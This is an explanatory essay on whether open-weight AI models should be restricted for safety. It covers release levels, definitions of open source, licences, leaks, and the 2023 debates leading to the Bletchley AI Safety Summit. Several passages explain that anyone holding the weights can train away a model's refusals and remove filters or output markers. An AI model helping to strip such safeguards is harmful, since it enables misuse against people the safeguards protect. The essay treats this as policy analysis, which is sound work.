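# Restricting open AI models: the argument from risk and the 2023 AI Safety Summit

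## What it means to release an AI model openly

A company that has trained an AI model can keep it on its own servers and offer access through a website or a paid connection. It can also publish the numbers that make the model work, so that anyone can download the model, change it and run it without asking the company. Whether governments should restrict such publication for safety reasons became a subject of active debate in 2023, the year Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. People who favour restriction point out that nobody can recall a published model and that users can remove its protections against misuse. Their opponents answer that published models let outsiders check the technology and prevent a few firms from controlling it. Both arguments depend on exactly what a developer releases, and "open" can refer to several different kinds of release.

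### Weights, training and fine-tuning

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible word, or piece of a word, is to come next. A chatbot writes by picking one, adding it to the text and running the calculation again. The program's code is fairly short. What the model has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers by which the program multiplies its input at each step. A leading model can have more than a trillion weights.

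Training sets the weights. They start out more or less random. The program reads a passage and predicts each next piece, and the developer's computers work out a penalty, the loss L, which is higher the less probability the program gave to the piece that actually followed. Calculus shows which way to nudge each weight so that the loss falls. One step of training is then

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

where θ stands for all the weights together, ∇L(θ) for the slope of the loss with respect to each of them, and η for the size of the nudge. After a vast number of such steps, on thousands of specialised chips, the developer has a model with general ability. The most capable general-purpose models of the day go by the name of frontier AI, a term the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) applies to tools that match or exceed the most advanced capabilities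 then available.

Fine-tuning continues a model's training from its finished weights, using a much smaller and more selective set of text, at a small fraction of the original cost. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses dangerous requests. The refusals are stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, so anyone who has the weights can try to remove them with more training.

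Running a model requires its weights and suitable hardware, but no training. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some open models fit on a personal device, while others need specialised machines. At one byte per weight, a model with 1.1 trillion weights takes up about 1.1 terabytes. That fits on a consumer external drive, but no ordinary computer can run the model at a useful speed.

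### What a developer can publish

A developer can release more than a model's weights. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, groups the parts of an AI system by what they let outsiders do. The weights, or at least some way to query and adapt the model, give outsiders access to the model itself. Records of the training data and the developer's own test results help them analyse the risks. Training code, technical papers and training settings help them build a similar model from scratch. The groups overlap, because outsiders also need the original data to replicate a model exactly. The developer chooses a licence too, which sets the legal terms for using what it publishes.

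From the releases of 2018 to 2022 Solaiman, who works on policy at Hugging Face, a website where developers post downloadable models, drew up a scale with six levels:

1. **Fully closed.** Nobody outside the developer can use the system, and outsiders may not know that it exists. DeepMind announced its language model Gopher but gave no access to it.
2. **Gradual or staged.** The developer releases the system in steps and studies the effects in between. OpenAI put out its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019, smallest first.
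3. **Hosted.** People type into a page or an app and read or look at what comes back, as with the image generator Midjourney.
4. **Cloud or API access.** Outsiders connect their own software to the model through an application programming interface (API). They can sometimes fine-tune it there, on the developer's machines and under the developer's eye.
5. **Downloadable.** Outsiders get the weights, while the developer holds back other parts, often the training data.
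6. **Fully open.** Every component is public. The volunteer collective EleutherAI released its GPT-J model this way, along with the dataset behind it.

These six categories do not quite form a single scale. Staged release is a timetable, and a model released this way can later move to another category. GPT-2, for example, is now downloadable. Gating, which limits access to approved users, can apply to hosted, API and downloadable models alike. But there is a clear division between API access and downloadable access. With hosted or API access, every request passes through machines the developer controls, whereas a downloaded model can run without them. In this debate, a closed model is one that runs only on machines the developer controls, however many people use it. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download.

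"Open source" has had a settled meaning in software since 1998, and the Open Source Initiative, which maintains that definition, has extended it to AI. Under version 1.0 of its AI definition, people must be free to use the system for any purpose and to study, modify and share it. So that they can modify it properly, they must also receive the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

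A developer that trained a model partly on private medical records cannot lawfully post them. The Open Source Initiative therefore requires the developer to describe such data in full and say how it obtained and filtered them. Its later clarification, *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, includes "all legally shareable data" in the list of required parts. The same conditions apply to weights taken alone, so a file of weights without the code and data information behind it counts as open-weight but not as "open source weights".

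Many people call a model open source when only its weights are public. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that most frontier models described as open source are really open-weight, because the developers keep back the datasets and the training pipeline. This looser usage is normal in China, where People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) says that "open source" in AI refers mainly to open weights. In 2023 there was no agreed definition, as Solaiman told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee within a week of the Bletchley summit (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). At the same hearing, Moez Draief of Mozilla.ai declined to name the minimum a model would need to qualify as open source. In the British debate of that year, "open source" therefore often means only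 that people could download the weights.

### Four cases

Anyone can download the weights of Ergo, a coding model that Amazon (2026) announced on 1 December 2026, so it is open-weight, but its licence sets conditions. Amazon wrote the licence itself, and Cornelißen (2026), in *Amazon Ergo*, judges it more generous than its name suggests but not open-source. Such terms are common. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, gives examples: the Chinese company Moonshot AI requires a separate agreement from firms that sell access to its Kimi K3 model and earn above $20 million, Meta has required products to carry the words "Built with Llama", and several developers forbid particular uses.

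It is doubtful that such terms restrain users much. Lambert remarks that the branding rules have mostly not been followed and that courts have not tested many of the conditions. Solaiman makes the more basic objection that a developer that cannot see how people use a downloaded model will rarely learn that someone has broken the licence. A permissive licence does not by itself make a model open source. The Chinese developer DeepSeek publishes weights under the MIT licence, one of the most liberal in software, but Lambert still classes its models as open weights.

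Suppose a laboratory sends its weights to two hundred approved researchers and nobody else. The model is not open-weight, because the public cannot download it; on Solaiman's scale it is downloadable behind a gate. Each researcher now has a complete copy. Solaiman calls gating an unreliable technical mechanism for downloads, because people share within their circles and the developer cannot tell when someone forwards the file, though the gate is still some barrier. Meta lost control of its LLaMA weights after a release of this kind in early 2023. The laboratory could instead keep the weights on its own servers and give the same researchers deeper access there, an arrangement known as structured access. In both schemes a committee vets applicants, but only structured access lets the laboratory withdraw access later.

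A closed model stays closed only while its weights are secure, because a leak can make it open-weight without anyone deciding to release it. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, planning to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days. A leak has the same technical result as an open release, and the developer loses the same powers. The legal result differs because a leaked model comes without a licence. This probably skews the benefits towards criminals, since a hospital or a software firm will hesitate to build on a leaked file, while a fraudster has no reason to.

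The most open models come with their data and code too. Lambert's examples include Pythia, from EleutherAI, and Olmo 3, a reasoning model that the American research institute Ai2 released in November 2025. OSPO Alliance (2025), a European open-source network, lists Pythia and an earlier OLMo as examples of open-source AI and says that Meta's Llama and Mixtral, from the French company Mistral, do not comply with the definition. Few prominent releases are this open. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) found that none of the sixteen notable open models it examined came with the data recipe the Initiative's definition requires, though it also describes a Swiss public consortium that released weights, data and training code together.

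Solaiman places BLOOM, a language model that more than a thousand researchers built in the open, at the fully open end of the scale because all its components are public. But BLOOM's licence restricts how people may use it, which is hard to reconcile with the freedom to use the system for any purpose.

For the argument about risk, whether a model's weights are public matters more than whether the model is open source, because a developer loses control of a finished model once its weights are public, even if nothing else is released. Releasing the data and code mostly affects how thoroughly outsiders can study the model. It also gives some help to people who want to misuse it, and Solaiman rates training code and similar material as high-risk because others can repurpose it.

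### What control remains after release

Tse and colleagues, whose framework is a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI, write that a developer can open a closed model later but can never reverse an open-weight release. This is a notable admission because Z.AI publishes frontier weights itself. The table shows the practical differences between open and closed models, following Tse and colleagues, Solaiman and Hedlin.

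| The developer wants to | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor use | Can log requests and look for patterns of abuse | Has no view of copies that others run |
| Ban a user | Can close the account | Has no account to close; can at most sue under the licence |
| Filter or ration output | Can screen requests and cap their number | Can supply a filter, which users can remove |
| Label output as AI-made | Can add a marker on the server | Can build one in, which users can strip out |
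| Patch a fault | Can update the service for everyone | Can publish a new version, which users may ignore |
| Withdraw the model | Can switch it off | Can take down its own download page; copies survive |

The middle column lists powers that a developer may use badly or not at all. Tse and colleagues concede that providers of closed models see little of what customers do with the output, and Solaiman notes that some attacks work through ordinary queries.

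Some oversight remains in the right-hand column. Many people use open-weight models through a company that hosts them, and the host can log requests and close accounts. Millward (2026) reports in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* that customers can use Amazon's own model, Ergo, through its cloud service or download it and run it themselves. Amazon keeps its controls over the cloud version, but a user it bans there can download the weights and keep using the model if they have the hardware to run it.

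A developer can do little about a model once its weights are out, so it has to do its safety work beforehand. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is one example. The company launched the model as a hosted service in October 2026 and said it had cut hacking material from the training data before releasing the weights, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). It released the weights about two weeks later (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). This was a staged release in Solaiman's sense, with a much shorter pause than OpenAI's for GPT-2.

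### Who releases open weights in late 2026

Kimi K3.1 Pro was also the strongest open-weight model in the world at the start of December 2026, and Ergo the strongest American one, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Raschka put Kimi about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Other prominent open-weight models include Z.AI's GLM 5.3, Mistral Large 4, Meta's Muse Spark Open and chipmaker Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra.

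Key open-weight releases have shifted to Chinese developers since the Bletchley summit. Lambert's timeline of these releases lists only models from Meta and Mistral for 2023, and only models from two Chinese companies, Z.AI and Moonshot, for 2026 up to August. Usage has also shifted toward Chinese models. They made up 41 percent of downloads from Hugging Face over the year to July 2026, according to a figure from the site that the Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported in Guangming Online's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). On OpenRouter, a service that routes developers' requests to the models they choose, Mozilla counted eight open-weight models among the ten busiest in August 2026, seven of them Chinese-built. OpenRouter's customers are not typical of AI users, most of whom never choose a model, so its ranking reflects software developers'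 choices more than the public's.

American companies still release open models, and some release closed ones as well. OpenAI, whose GPT models are closed, published the weights of a separate model, gpt-oss, in August 2025 under a permissive licence.

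## How open release came to be debated as a question of risk

For most of the 2010s AI researchers routinely published their work. Google and Facebook gave away TensorFlow and PyTorch, the software frameworks that much of the field still uses. According to a 2024 essay by the British policy institute Chatham House, the philosopher Nick Bostrom concluded in 2017 that openness would most probably do more good than harm in the short and medium term. By June 2023 two US senators were demanding that Meta explain how it had come to let researchers download a language model. Models had become far more capable by then, and people had also begun to debate the risks of releasing them openly.

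Framing a debate settles what it is about, usually before anyone argues. It also affects who has to prove their case and what evidence they can use. The same release looks quite different under each of four common frames.

| Frame | Question | Who has to make the case | Evidence that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific openness | Can other researchers check the work and build on it? | Whoever withholds the model | Replications; faults that outsiders found |
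| Competition | Who can afford to build and sell products with it? | Whoever would keep rivals out | Costs, market shares, licence terms |
| Rights | Whose writing, pictures or likeness went into it or came out of it, and did they consent? | The developer or user who took them | Records of training data; complaints and lawsuits |
| Safety | What harm could someone do with it? | Whoever releases the model | Cases of misuse; tests of dangerous abilities; forecasts |

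Either side can use any of these frames. A supporter of open release can appeal to safety, because outsiders find faults in the models. An opponent can appeal to rights, because people use downloaded image models to make sexual pictures of real women.

When evidence is scarce, as it was for language models in 2023, whoever bears the burden of proof will probably lose the argument. Air Street Press, the publication of an investment firm, argued in 2024 that the burden falls on anyone "trying to fundamentally change how we develop and use technology", by which it meant those who would restrict open models. The senators had placed the burden on Meta, so they and Air Street Press could have agreed on every fact about the model and still disagreed about what to do.

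### GPT-2, 2019

The first prominent dispute over whether a model was too risky to release openly began on 14 February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2 and withheld the full version. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others, or mass-produce abuse and spam. Even on familiar subjects, the model wrote reasonable text only about half the time. OpenAI called its decision an experiment and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right. It expected others to reproduce the model and hoped mainly to gain time for a discussion.

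Many researchers thought OpenAI's decision to withhold the model violated scientific norms. In reactions collected by Packt Hub, Anima Anandkumar accused OpenAI of spreading fear and thwarting reproducibility, and Mark Riedl said the decision made the model look more important than it was and prevented anyone from replicating it.

In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), Jeremy Howard, who had helped develop the methods behind such models, tried to work out what OpenAI's delay would achieve. He estimated that eighty rented graphics processors could train a copy in a month for about $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. The delay would therefore give the public a couple of months to prepare. It would also shut out small organisations, but a foreign government planning to disrupt an election could easily pay for a copy. Howard did not know whether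 OpenAI should release the model, because publication would bring misuse sooner but secrecy would leave potential victims with fewer defences.

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages and gave research partners early access to the larger versions. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that a group of students and a student working alone each replicated the model between stages. The group published its version, partly to show that it could be done, while the other student decided against publishing after talking to researchers. OpenAI staff watched public forums for signs of misuse and found people discussing it, but nobody with evident plans and skills. They thought press coverage of the announcement had prompted much of this discussion.

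When OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2 in November 2019, it reported that readers in a Cornell University survey had given the model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next size down. The small difference made the company more willing to release it. Terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that they could fine-tune the model to write propaganda for four ideologies, but OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

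That finding is weaker than it looks because, as Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged, they could not see what states or organised criminals were doing, and it was still difficult to get convincing messages out of the model without much human oversight. The lack of observed misuse may have meant that release was safe, or only that GPT-2 was not yet very useful to criminals. But the episode changed how some developers behaved. Grover's developers, who had built a model that wrote fake news so that researchers could study it, also released their work in steps, and Hugging Face kept some of its internal language models private.

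### OpenAI's turn from openness

In June 2020, OpenAI offered GPT-3 through an API and did not plan to publish the weights. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons: selling access would help pay for its research, few others could afford to run models that large, and the company could cut off customers who misused the API.

OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023, and this time it also withheld the details of how it built the model. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) left out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, defended the decision in an interview with James Vincent, *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*. He said of the company's earlier openness, "Flat out, we were wrong," and argued that it made no sense to open-source AI if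 it was going to become extremely powerful.

Sutskever called safety "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", but expected that to change as models became able to do more harm. He repeated part of this view at Stanford in April, according to Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023). He accepted that openness keeps power from concentrating among those who build AI, but thought open-sourcing the powerful models of the future would be irresponsible. He did not think current models were that capable.

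Critics based part of their reply on safety. Ben Schmidt of the software company Nomic AI told Vincent that people could not judge where GPT-4 would fail without knowing what its training data contained. Sutskever conceded some merit in the idea that wider study helps develop safeguards, and pointed to the access OpenAI gave selected institutions. Jess Whittlestone, head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, thought OpenAI's reasons were good but worried about centralised power. She thought that individual companies should not make such decisions, and that independent third parties should help judge whether a model is fit for release.

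Mollman (2023), in *OpenAI is getting trolled for its name after refusing to be open*, adds a possible motive for that refusal, which concerns rights. Artists were suing the makers of image generators for training on their work, and publishing a list of training data makes such lawsuits easier. Sutskever did not reply when Vincent asked him whether OpenAI could rule out pirated material in its data.

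### The LLaMA leak and the senators' letter

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, on 24 February 2023 and let only approved researchers download the weights. Within about a week somebody had leaked them, and anyone could get a copy. Guzman (2023), in *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I*, reported that the leak had intensified an existing argument between researchers who wanted more outsiders to test such systems and others who feared that criminals would manipulate them. Meta said it would continue its open research.

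On 6 June Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the senior Democrat and Republican on a U.S. Senate subcommittee on technology and law, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg. Their letter followed a May hearing at which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had testified. The senators agreed that outsiders could find and fix faults in an open model, and that open-source AI could help stop a few corporations from dominating the field. But they also asked Meta what risk assessments it had done, why it had not used an API, and whether it had any policy on when a model should stay private.

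The senators' evidence of harm was thin. They noted that ChatGPT refused to write a message pretending to be from someone's son who needed money, while LLaMA wrote it. Meta had released LLaMA as a raw text predictor, with no fine-tuning for refusals, so this result was predictable, though it does support the senators' complaint that Meta had done little to prevent abuse. Their examples of actual use were people automating conversations on the dating app Tinder and a Stanford chatbot that had given false answers.

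They also misread a statistic. In a passage on the image generator Stable Diffusion, they wrote that 96 percent of pornographic deepfakes feature women, but according to the headline in their footnote, 96 percent of deepfake videos are pornographic.

The letter's stronger argument was that Meta, unlike the provider of a closed model, could no longer respond to abuse. This argument did not depend on how much harm LLaMA had already done. VentureBeat reported that experts saw the letter as a threat to open-source AI. Zuckerberg declined to comment but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science at a company meeting.

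### The Google memo

The leak also had commercial consequences, which Luke Sernau, a Google engineer, described in an internal memo in early April 2023. Patel and Ahmad (2023), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, published the memo on 4 May as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. *A senior Google engineer just referenced Warren Buffett's decades-old economic moat theory* (Daniel, 2023) named Sernau as its author. Sernau argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a moat, meaning an advantage that keeps competitors away, because volunteers working from the leaked weights were doing with $100 what Google struggled to do with $10 million.

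Much of the saving came from a technique called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A layer of a model holds its weights in a large table of numbers, the matrix W, with d rows and k columns. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every entry. LoRA leaves W alone and learns a correction from two much thinner matrices:

W′ = W + BA

B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where r is a small number the user chooses. Training adjusts r(d + k) numbers instead of d × k. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows and an r of 8, that is 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million, a 256-fold reduction. Sernau put the largest reductions at several thousand-fold. Users could also share the small correction separately from the original weights.

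Sernau argued on commercial grounds that Google should publish the weights of some small models, since few customers would pay for a restricted model when a free one was about as good. In a remark directly relevant to safety, he added that companies that kept tight control over how people used their models were maintaining "a fiction", because anyone with forbidden purposes could use a free model instead.

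Patel and Ahmad stressed that the memo was one employee's opinion and that they disagreed with it. The memo's evidence also didn't fully support its title. The $100 covered only the modification of a model that Meta had already trained at far greater cost. Cheap fine-tuning makes a published model hard to control, but if only a few companies can afford to train strong models, their decisions about release matter a great deal. In late 2026, open-weight models are still a few months behind closed ones. Sernau correctly predicted that the gap would be small, but his prediction that open models would pull ahead has not come true so far.

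Journalists soon drew security lessons from the leaked memo, which was a business document. The Economist's *What does a leaked Google memo reveal about the future of AI?* (2023) warned that easier access would let bad actors fine-tune models for disinformation, would defeat Western efforts to keep the technology from hostile regimes, and would make AI harder to regulate. By November, a Politico briefing that OpenUK (2023) reproduced dated the debate over open-source AI to "at least" the memo's publication, though researchers had been having a version of that debate since GPT-2.

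### Extinction, the taskforce and "frontier AI"

In 2019 OpenAI had worried about spam and fake news, but in spring 2023 public discussion turned to much larger dangers. Ian Hogarth, a British technology investor, urged companies in an April essay in the Financial Times to slow the race towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. He warned that "God-like AI" could be "a force beyond our control or understanding" and might destroy humanity, according to the summary by Longreads (2023). He asked for more safety research, cooperation between companies and some government oversight. He was mainly concerned about the race between laboratories, not the publication of weights.

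At the end of May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The statement did not mention open models either. The risk of extinction is a reason to restrict the publication of model weights only if publishing them makes catastrophe more likely, and neither Hogarth's warning nor the statement showed that it does.

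But these warnings now had a place in British policy. On 18 June the government named Hogarth chair of its Foundation Model Taskforce, which had £100 million in initial public funding. Foundation models are large, general-purpose systems that others adapt to particular tasks. UKTN's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to chair AI taskforce* (2023) quoted the extinction warning and noted that Hogarth would answer directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. The Financial Express' *Tech entrepreneur Hogarth to head UK's AI taskforce* (2023) reported that the taskforce would carry out safety research before the autumn summit. The UK government (2023) said that he had agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies building foundation models or safety tools for them.

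In July, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) treated the new concern as a matter for regulation. Its subtitle, "Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety", presented the most advanced AI as a public-safety problem. The twenty-four authors included people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, along with academics and staff of policy institutes such as the Centre for the Governance of AI. Companies that might face the rules were helping to develop the ideas behind them. This is common in technical fields, where firms employ many of the experts, and the list of authors alone cannot show whose interests prevailed. "Frontier AI" later became the subject of the Bletchley summit.

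People still debated open release on grounds other than safety. Meta released Llama 2 the same month under a licence it called open source, a label the Open Source Initiative rejected. Open Future's *Open Source, AI and the Paradox of Open* (2023) discusses a paper from that August by David Gray Widder, Sarah West and Meredith Whittaker, who were concerned mainly with power. They argued that even the most open models do not by themselves create real competition, because a handful of companies own the computers needed to train and run them at scale. This is a criticism of Meta's kind of openness, but not an argument for closed models. In France, President Macron had announced money for open generative AI in June, the same month Britain appointed Hogarth.

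### The commercial explanation

Many critics believe that companies closed their models for money and found the safety argument convenient. Air Street Press wrote that safety might be the rationale for restricting powerful models, but that the reason would end up being profit from a protected market. The firm behind it compiles the annual *State of AI Report*, which Hogarth had co-written, so the disagreement was among a fairly small group of people. Chatham House complained that the large companies usually equated closed AI with responsible AI and left out the danger of centralised control. Some critics also accuse these companies of regulatory capture, seeking rules that would shut out competitors.

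There is good evidence for a commercial motive. In March 2023 Sutskever ranked competition above safety as a reason for secrecy, and OpenAI listed revenue first among its reasons for the API. OpenAI (2024) said that by 2017 it knew it would need billions of dollars a year, far more than it could raise as a non-profit. A company in that position has an obvious reason to sell its best model and hide how it works. In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had reduced OpenAI's lead with an open model, Altman said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open-sourcing its technology (Fortune, 2025). The timing suggests that competition contributed both to OpenAI's secrecy and to its later doubts about it.

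Money explains the earlier decisions less well. In a 2016 email, Sutskever told Elon Musk that it would make sense to be less open as the company got closer to building AI, and Musk agreed. OpenAI published this exchange while Musk was suing it, and the quoted passage includes no reason for the change, so it shows only that the plan existed by 2016. GPT-2 is better evidence, because OpenAI withheld it more than a year before launching the API, which OpenAI (2024) describes as its first product, and then gave it away. The company had no sales to protect when it withheld GPT-2, though it might have wanted publicity to attract investors, as Riedl's complaint about hype implies.

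*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) found that the language of safety and risk dominates OpenAI's public communication. This finding does not show whether the company uses that language out of sincere concern or calculation.

Meta also had commercial reasons for its openness. The senators noted that its chief AI scientist had called open models key to its commercial success, and Sernau thought the leak had given Meta "an entire planet's worth of free labor", since outsiders were improving a design that it could use directly in its own products. Businesses on both sides stood to gain from the positions they took, and a government cannot judge from their motives how dangerous an open release would be.

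## What was argued in Britain before the Summit

In the autumn of 2023, while ministers prepared for the Summit, due to open at Bletchley Park on 1 November, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee was studying large language models. The committee accepted written evidence until 5 September, according to UK Parliament's *Large language models*, and asked what would follow if open-source models proliferated. It heard its first witnesses a week later. Few people involved in the Summit preparations or the inquiry wanted to ban open models or have developers publish everything. They disagreed about how soon publication would become dangerous, and whether letting a handful of companies control AI was more dangerous than publication.

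### Limiting the Summit to frontier AI

In September the government decided that the Summit would discuss frontier AI and some narrower systems with dangerous abilities. Delegates would concentrate on misuse, for example to plan a biological or cyber attack, and on loss of control.

This choice mattered for open models because they were not at the frontier. Ben Brooks, head of public policy at Stability AI, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 12 September that the most powerful open language model had come out the week before, with funding from the government of Abu Dhabi. He said it rivalled GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had already surpassed with GPT-4. Delegates at the Summit could therefore discuss what would happen when somebody released a much stronger open model, but the agenda largely excluded what people were doing with the existing ones.

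Ian Hogarth, who chaired the government's AI taskforce, gave the same committee his reasons for looking ahead. He said the computing power available to a single model had grown by a factor of 100 million in a decade, though the government's October paper put the factor at 55 million. Either figure means that it doubled roughly every four and a half months. He thought it might grow by another factor of a million in the next ten years. Other developers also caught up quickly. When OpenAI trained GPT-3, it had the only model of that size, but by September 2023 there were more than a hundred. Hogarth expected about ten models on the scale of GPT-4 by the middle of 2024, and said that "the question is how safe that proliferation is."

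Hogarth defended focusing on national security first. Specialists were warning of serious increases in some risks, he said, and his team was small, with ten researchers after eleven weeks. "If you try to do everything at once, you tend to do nothing," he told the peers. The team had started as the Foundation Model Taskforce and now had "Frontier AI" in its name. Baroness Harding pointed out that its advisory board included the head of the intelligence agency GCHQ but no ethicist and nobody from civil society. Hogarth replied that the board did have a family doctor and that more appointments would follow.

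Officials published their preparatory papers in the last week of October, the main one on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. In a companion paper on future risks, the Government Office for Science sketched five scenarios for 2030. In one, developers release highly capable but unpredictable open-source models, which do serious harm through misuse and accidents. Planners use such scenarios to test policies, not to make predictions, but this one shows that officials saw open release as one plausible route to such harm.

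On 27 October the government added *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, a voluntary list of nine kinds of practice for companies. Two of these were securing model weights, and preventing and monitoring misuse. A developer that publishes its weights could not fully follow this advice. For the Summit, leading companies described their own policies. Google DeepMind's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) emphasized benefits such as breast cancer detection and flood forecasting, which the company wanted people to keep in mind as they developed guardrails.

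Open models were viewed more favourably at the 24 events that officials held or planned with businesses, academics and charities. The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), which summarises the events, mentions open-source AI once, as an opportunity. Some participants thought it could give Britain a competitive advantage by widening access to the technology, and expected most real-world use of AI to rely on open-source models. Some also worried that complicated rules would favour large companies, many of them foreign.

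The officials stressed that a single participant's view was enough for inclusion, that participants did not have to supply evidence, and that the government endorsed none of the views. The passage on open source therefore shows only that ministers had heard the case. Participants broadly agreed that the frontier risks on the Summit's agenda were real, but many were unsure how large they were, and the officials recorded a general wish for better evidence.

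### Hogarth and Brooks on open models

The most careful exchange about open models that autumn was at the Lords hearing. Hogarth called the subject one of the hardest problems and began with the problems with closed models. He said outsiders could not settle questions about bias or copyright in GPT-4 because they did not know what OpenAI had trained it on. The company with the best model also attracted the most customers, and their money helped it stay ahead. Finally, a government that wanted to use sensitive taxpayer data would have to decide whether to send it to Google, OpenAI or Anthropic.

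He then said of open models that the word "open" has pleasant associations, but that companies often publish technology to weaken a competitor, as Google did when it developed Android to catch up with Apple. He pointed out that society does not allow open research into making viruses more dangerous, and that scientists do that work in secure laboratories. He argued that a closed model gives a government "something closer to an off switch", whereas an open release can lead to "irreversible proliferation". He added that openness can speed up the whole field, which is itself a risk if developers are already building new abilities faster than they can make them safe.

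Hogarth's comparison with virus research assumes that the models' danger is already clear, but for language models in 2023 it was not. His argument about speed is hard to assess because openness also helps people who work on safety, and nobody at the hearing had evidence on which effect was larger. His best evidence was that criminals had already fine-tuned open image generators to produce child sexual abuse material, the worst known use of open models at the time. But this crime needed no frontier model and fell outside the main subject of the Summit, which the government had organised around dangers that open models might bring later.

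Brooks spoke for a company that published its models and had a direct interest in the answer. He said he agreed with much of what Hogarth had said. His case for openness was mostly practical. GPT-4 had cost about $100 million to develop, which no small firm could afford, but a small firm could adapt someone else's published model. Stability AI had fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 within days. For a time in August the result was the best-performing open language model in the world, and people downloaded it about 300,000 times in a month. Brooks also used Hogarth's concern about sovereignty to argue for publication, since a hospital or a ministry could inspect a published model before using it and keep its data in-house.

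On risk, Brooks thought people were mixing up three different problems:

- **Unreliable products.** A chatbot might give bad financial advice. Regulators for each sector should set minimum standards, whether the model is open or closed.
- **New dangerous abilities.** The largest models might help someone make a harmful molecule. Brooks expected developers of such models to have to pass an evaluation before they could "perhaps release" them.
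- **Deliberate misuse of ordinary models.** People might use them to write disinformation or find flaws in software. Here he wanted several layers of protection: training inside the model, filters in the application, and detection by social media platforms and search engines.

With the second of these, one of Britain's leading open developers accepted that some models should be tested before publication, and that some might fail. Brooks's disagreement with Hogarth was therefore narrower than "open or closed" suggests, and mainly concerned ordinary models, which Brooks thought a company could make both "open and safe". His layers are weakest in Hogarth's example. Somebody who runs an image generator at home does not use the company's application, so the application's filters have no effect, and criminals had already trained the model to produce what they wanted.

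Brooks himself conceded another difficulty, that responsibility for safety is less clear with open models. OpenAI trains its model, hosts it and builds the chatbot, so it is clear who must fix a problem. One organisation may train an open model, another adapt it and a third build the product, and each can assume that safety is somebody else's job.

The other two witnesses did not take a side. Jean Innes, the incoming head of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, called the choice "properly difficult". She said language models were already "out in the wild" and could not be taken back, so the response had to be fast. Parliament had passed its law on fertility treatment twelve years after the first test-tube baby, and she said it would not have that long for AI. She wanted regulators to keep their separate sectors, with a central body to help them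 assess risk.

Neil Lawrence, professor of machine learning at Cambridge, compared the debate over open AI models to the dispute over security technology in the early days of the internet. Defence officials had worried about making strong protection widely available, but without it nobody could have done business online. Lawrence was wary of simple answers and did not offer one. He thought concerns about bad actors were serious, but he also saw "a very serious danger of regulatory capture", because the big technology companies wanted closed systems that would protect them from disruption.

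### What the companies wanted

Google and Microsoft told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that they were generally very supportive of open technology. But they thought powerful language models, once openly available, would pose security risks significant enough to require more guardrails. How much restriction this meant depends on where a model becomes "powerful". A high threshold would have restricted very little, but a low one would have limited the free alternatives to products the two companies sold. Microsoft had interests on both sides, as OpenAI's main backer and Meta's partner in releasing Llama 2.

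Meta had made its case to the British public in July, when it published Llama 2. Dame Wendy Hall, who had co-chaired a government review of AI, said that releasing the model was like "giving people a template to build a nuclear bomb". Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs and a former deputy prime minister, called this "complete hyperbole" in The Irish Times' *Talk of AI dangers has 'run ahead of the technology'* (2023). He argued that the danger people feared came from a future system that could think for itself and reproduce, and that the models Meta was publishing were "far, far, far short of that" and in many ways "quite stupid". He said that 350 people had spent months testing Llama 2 for problems, and that other firms were already publishing models all the time.

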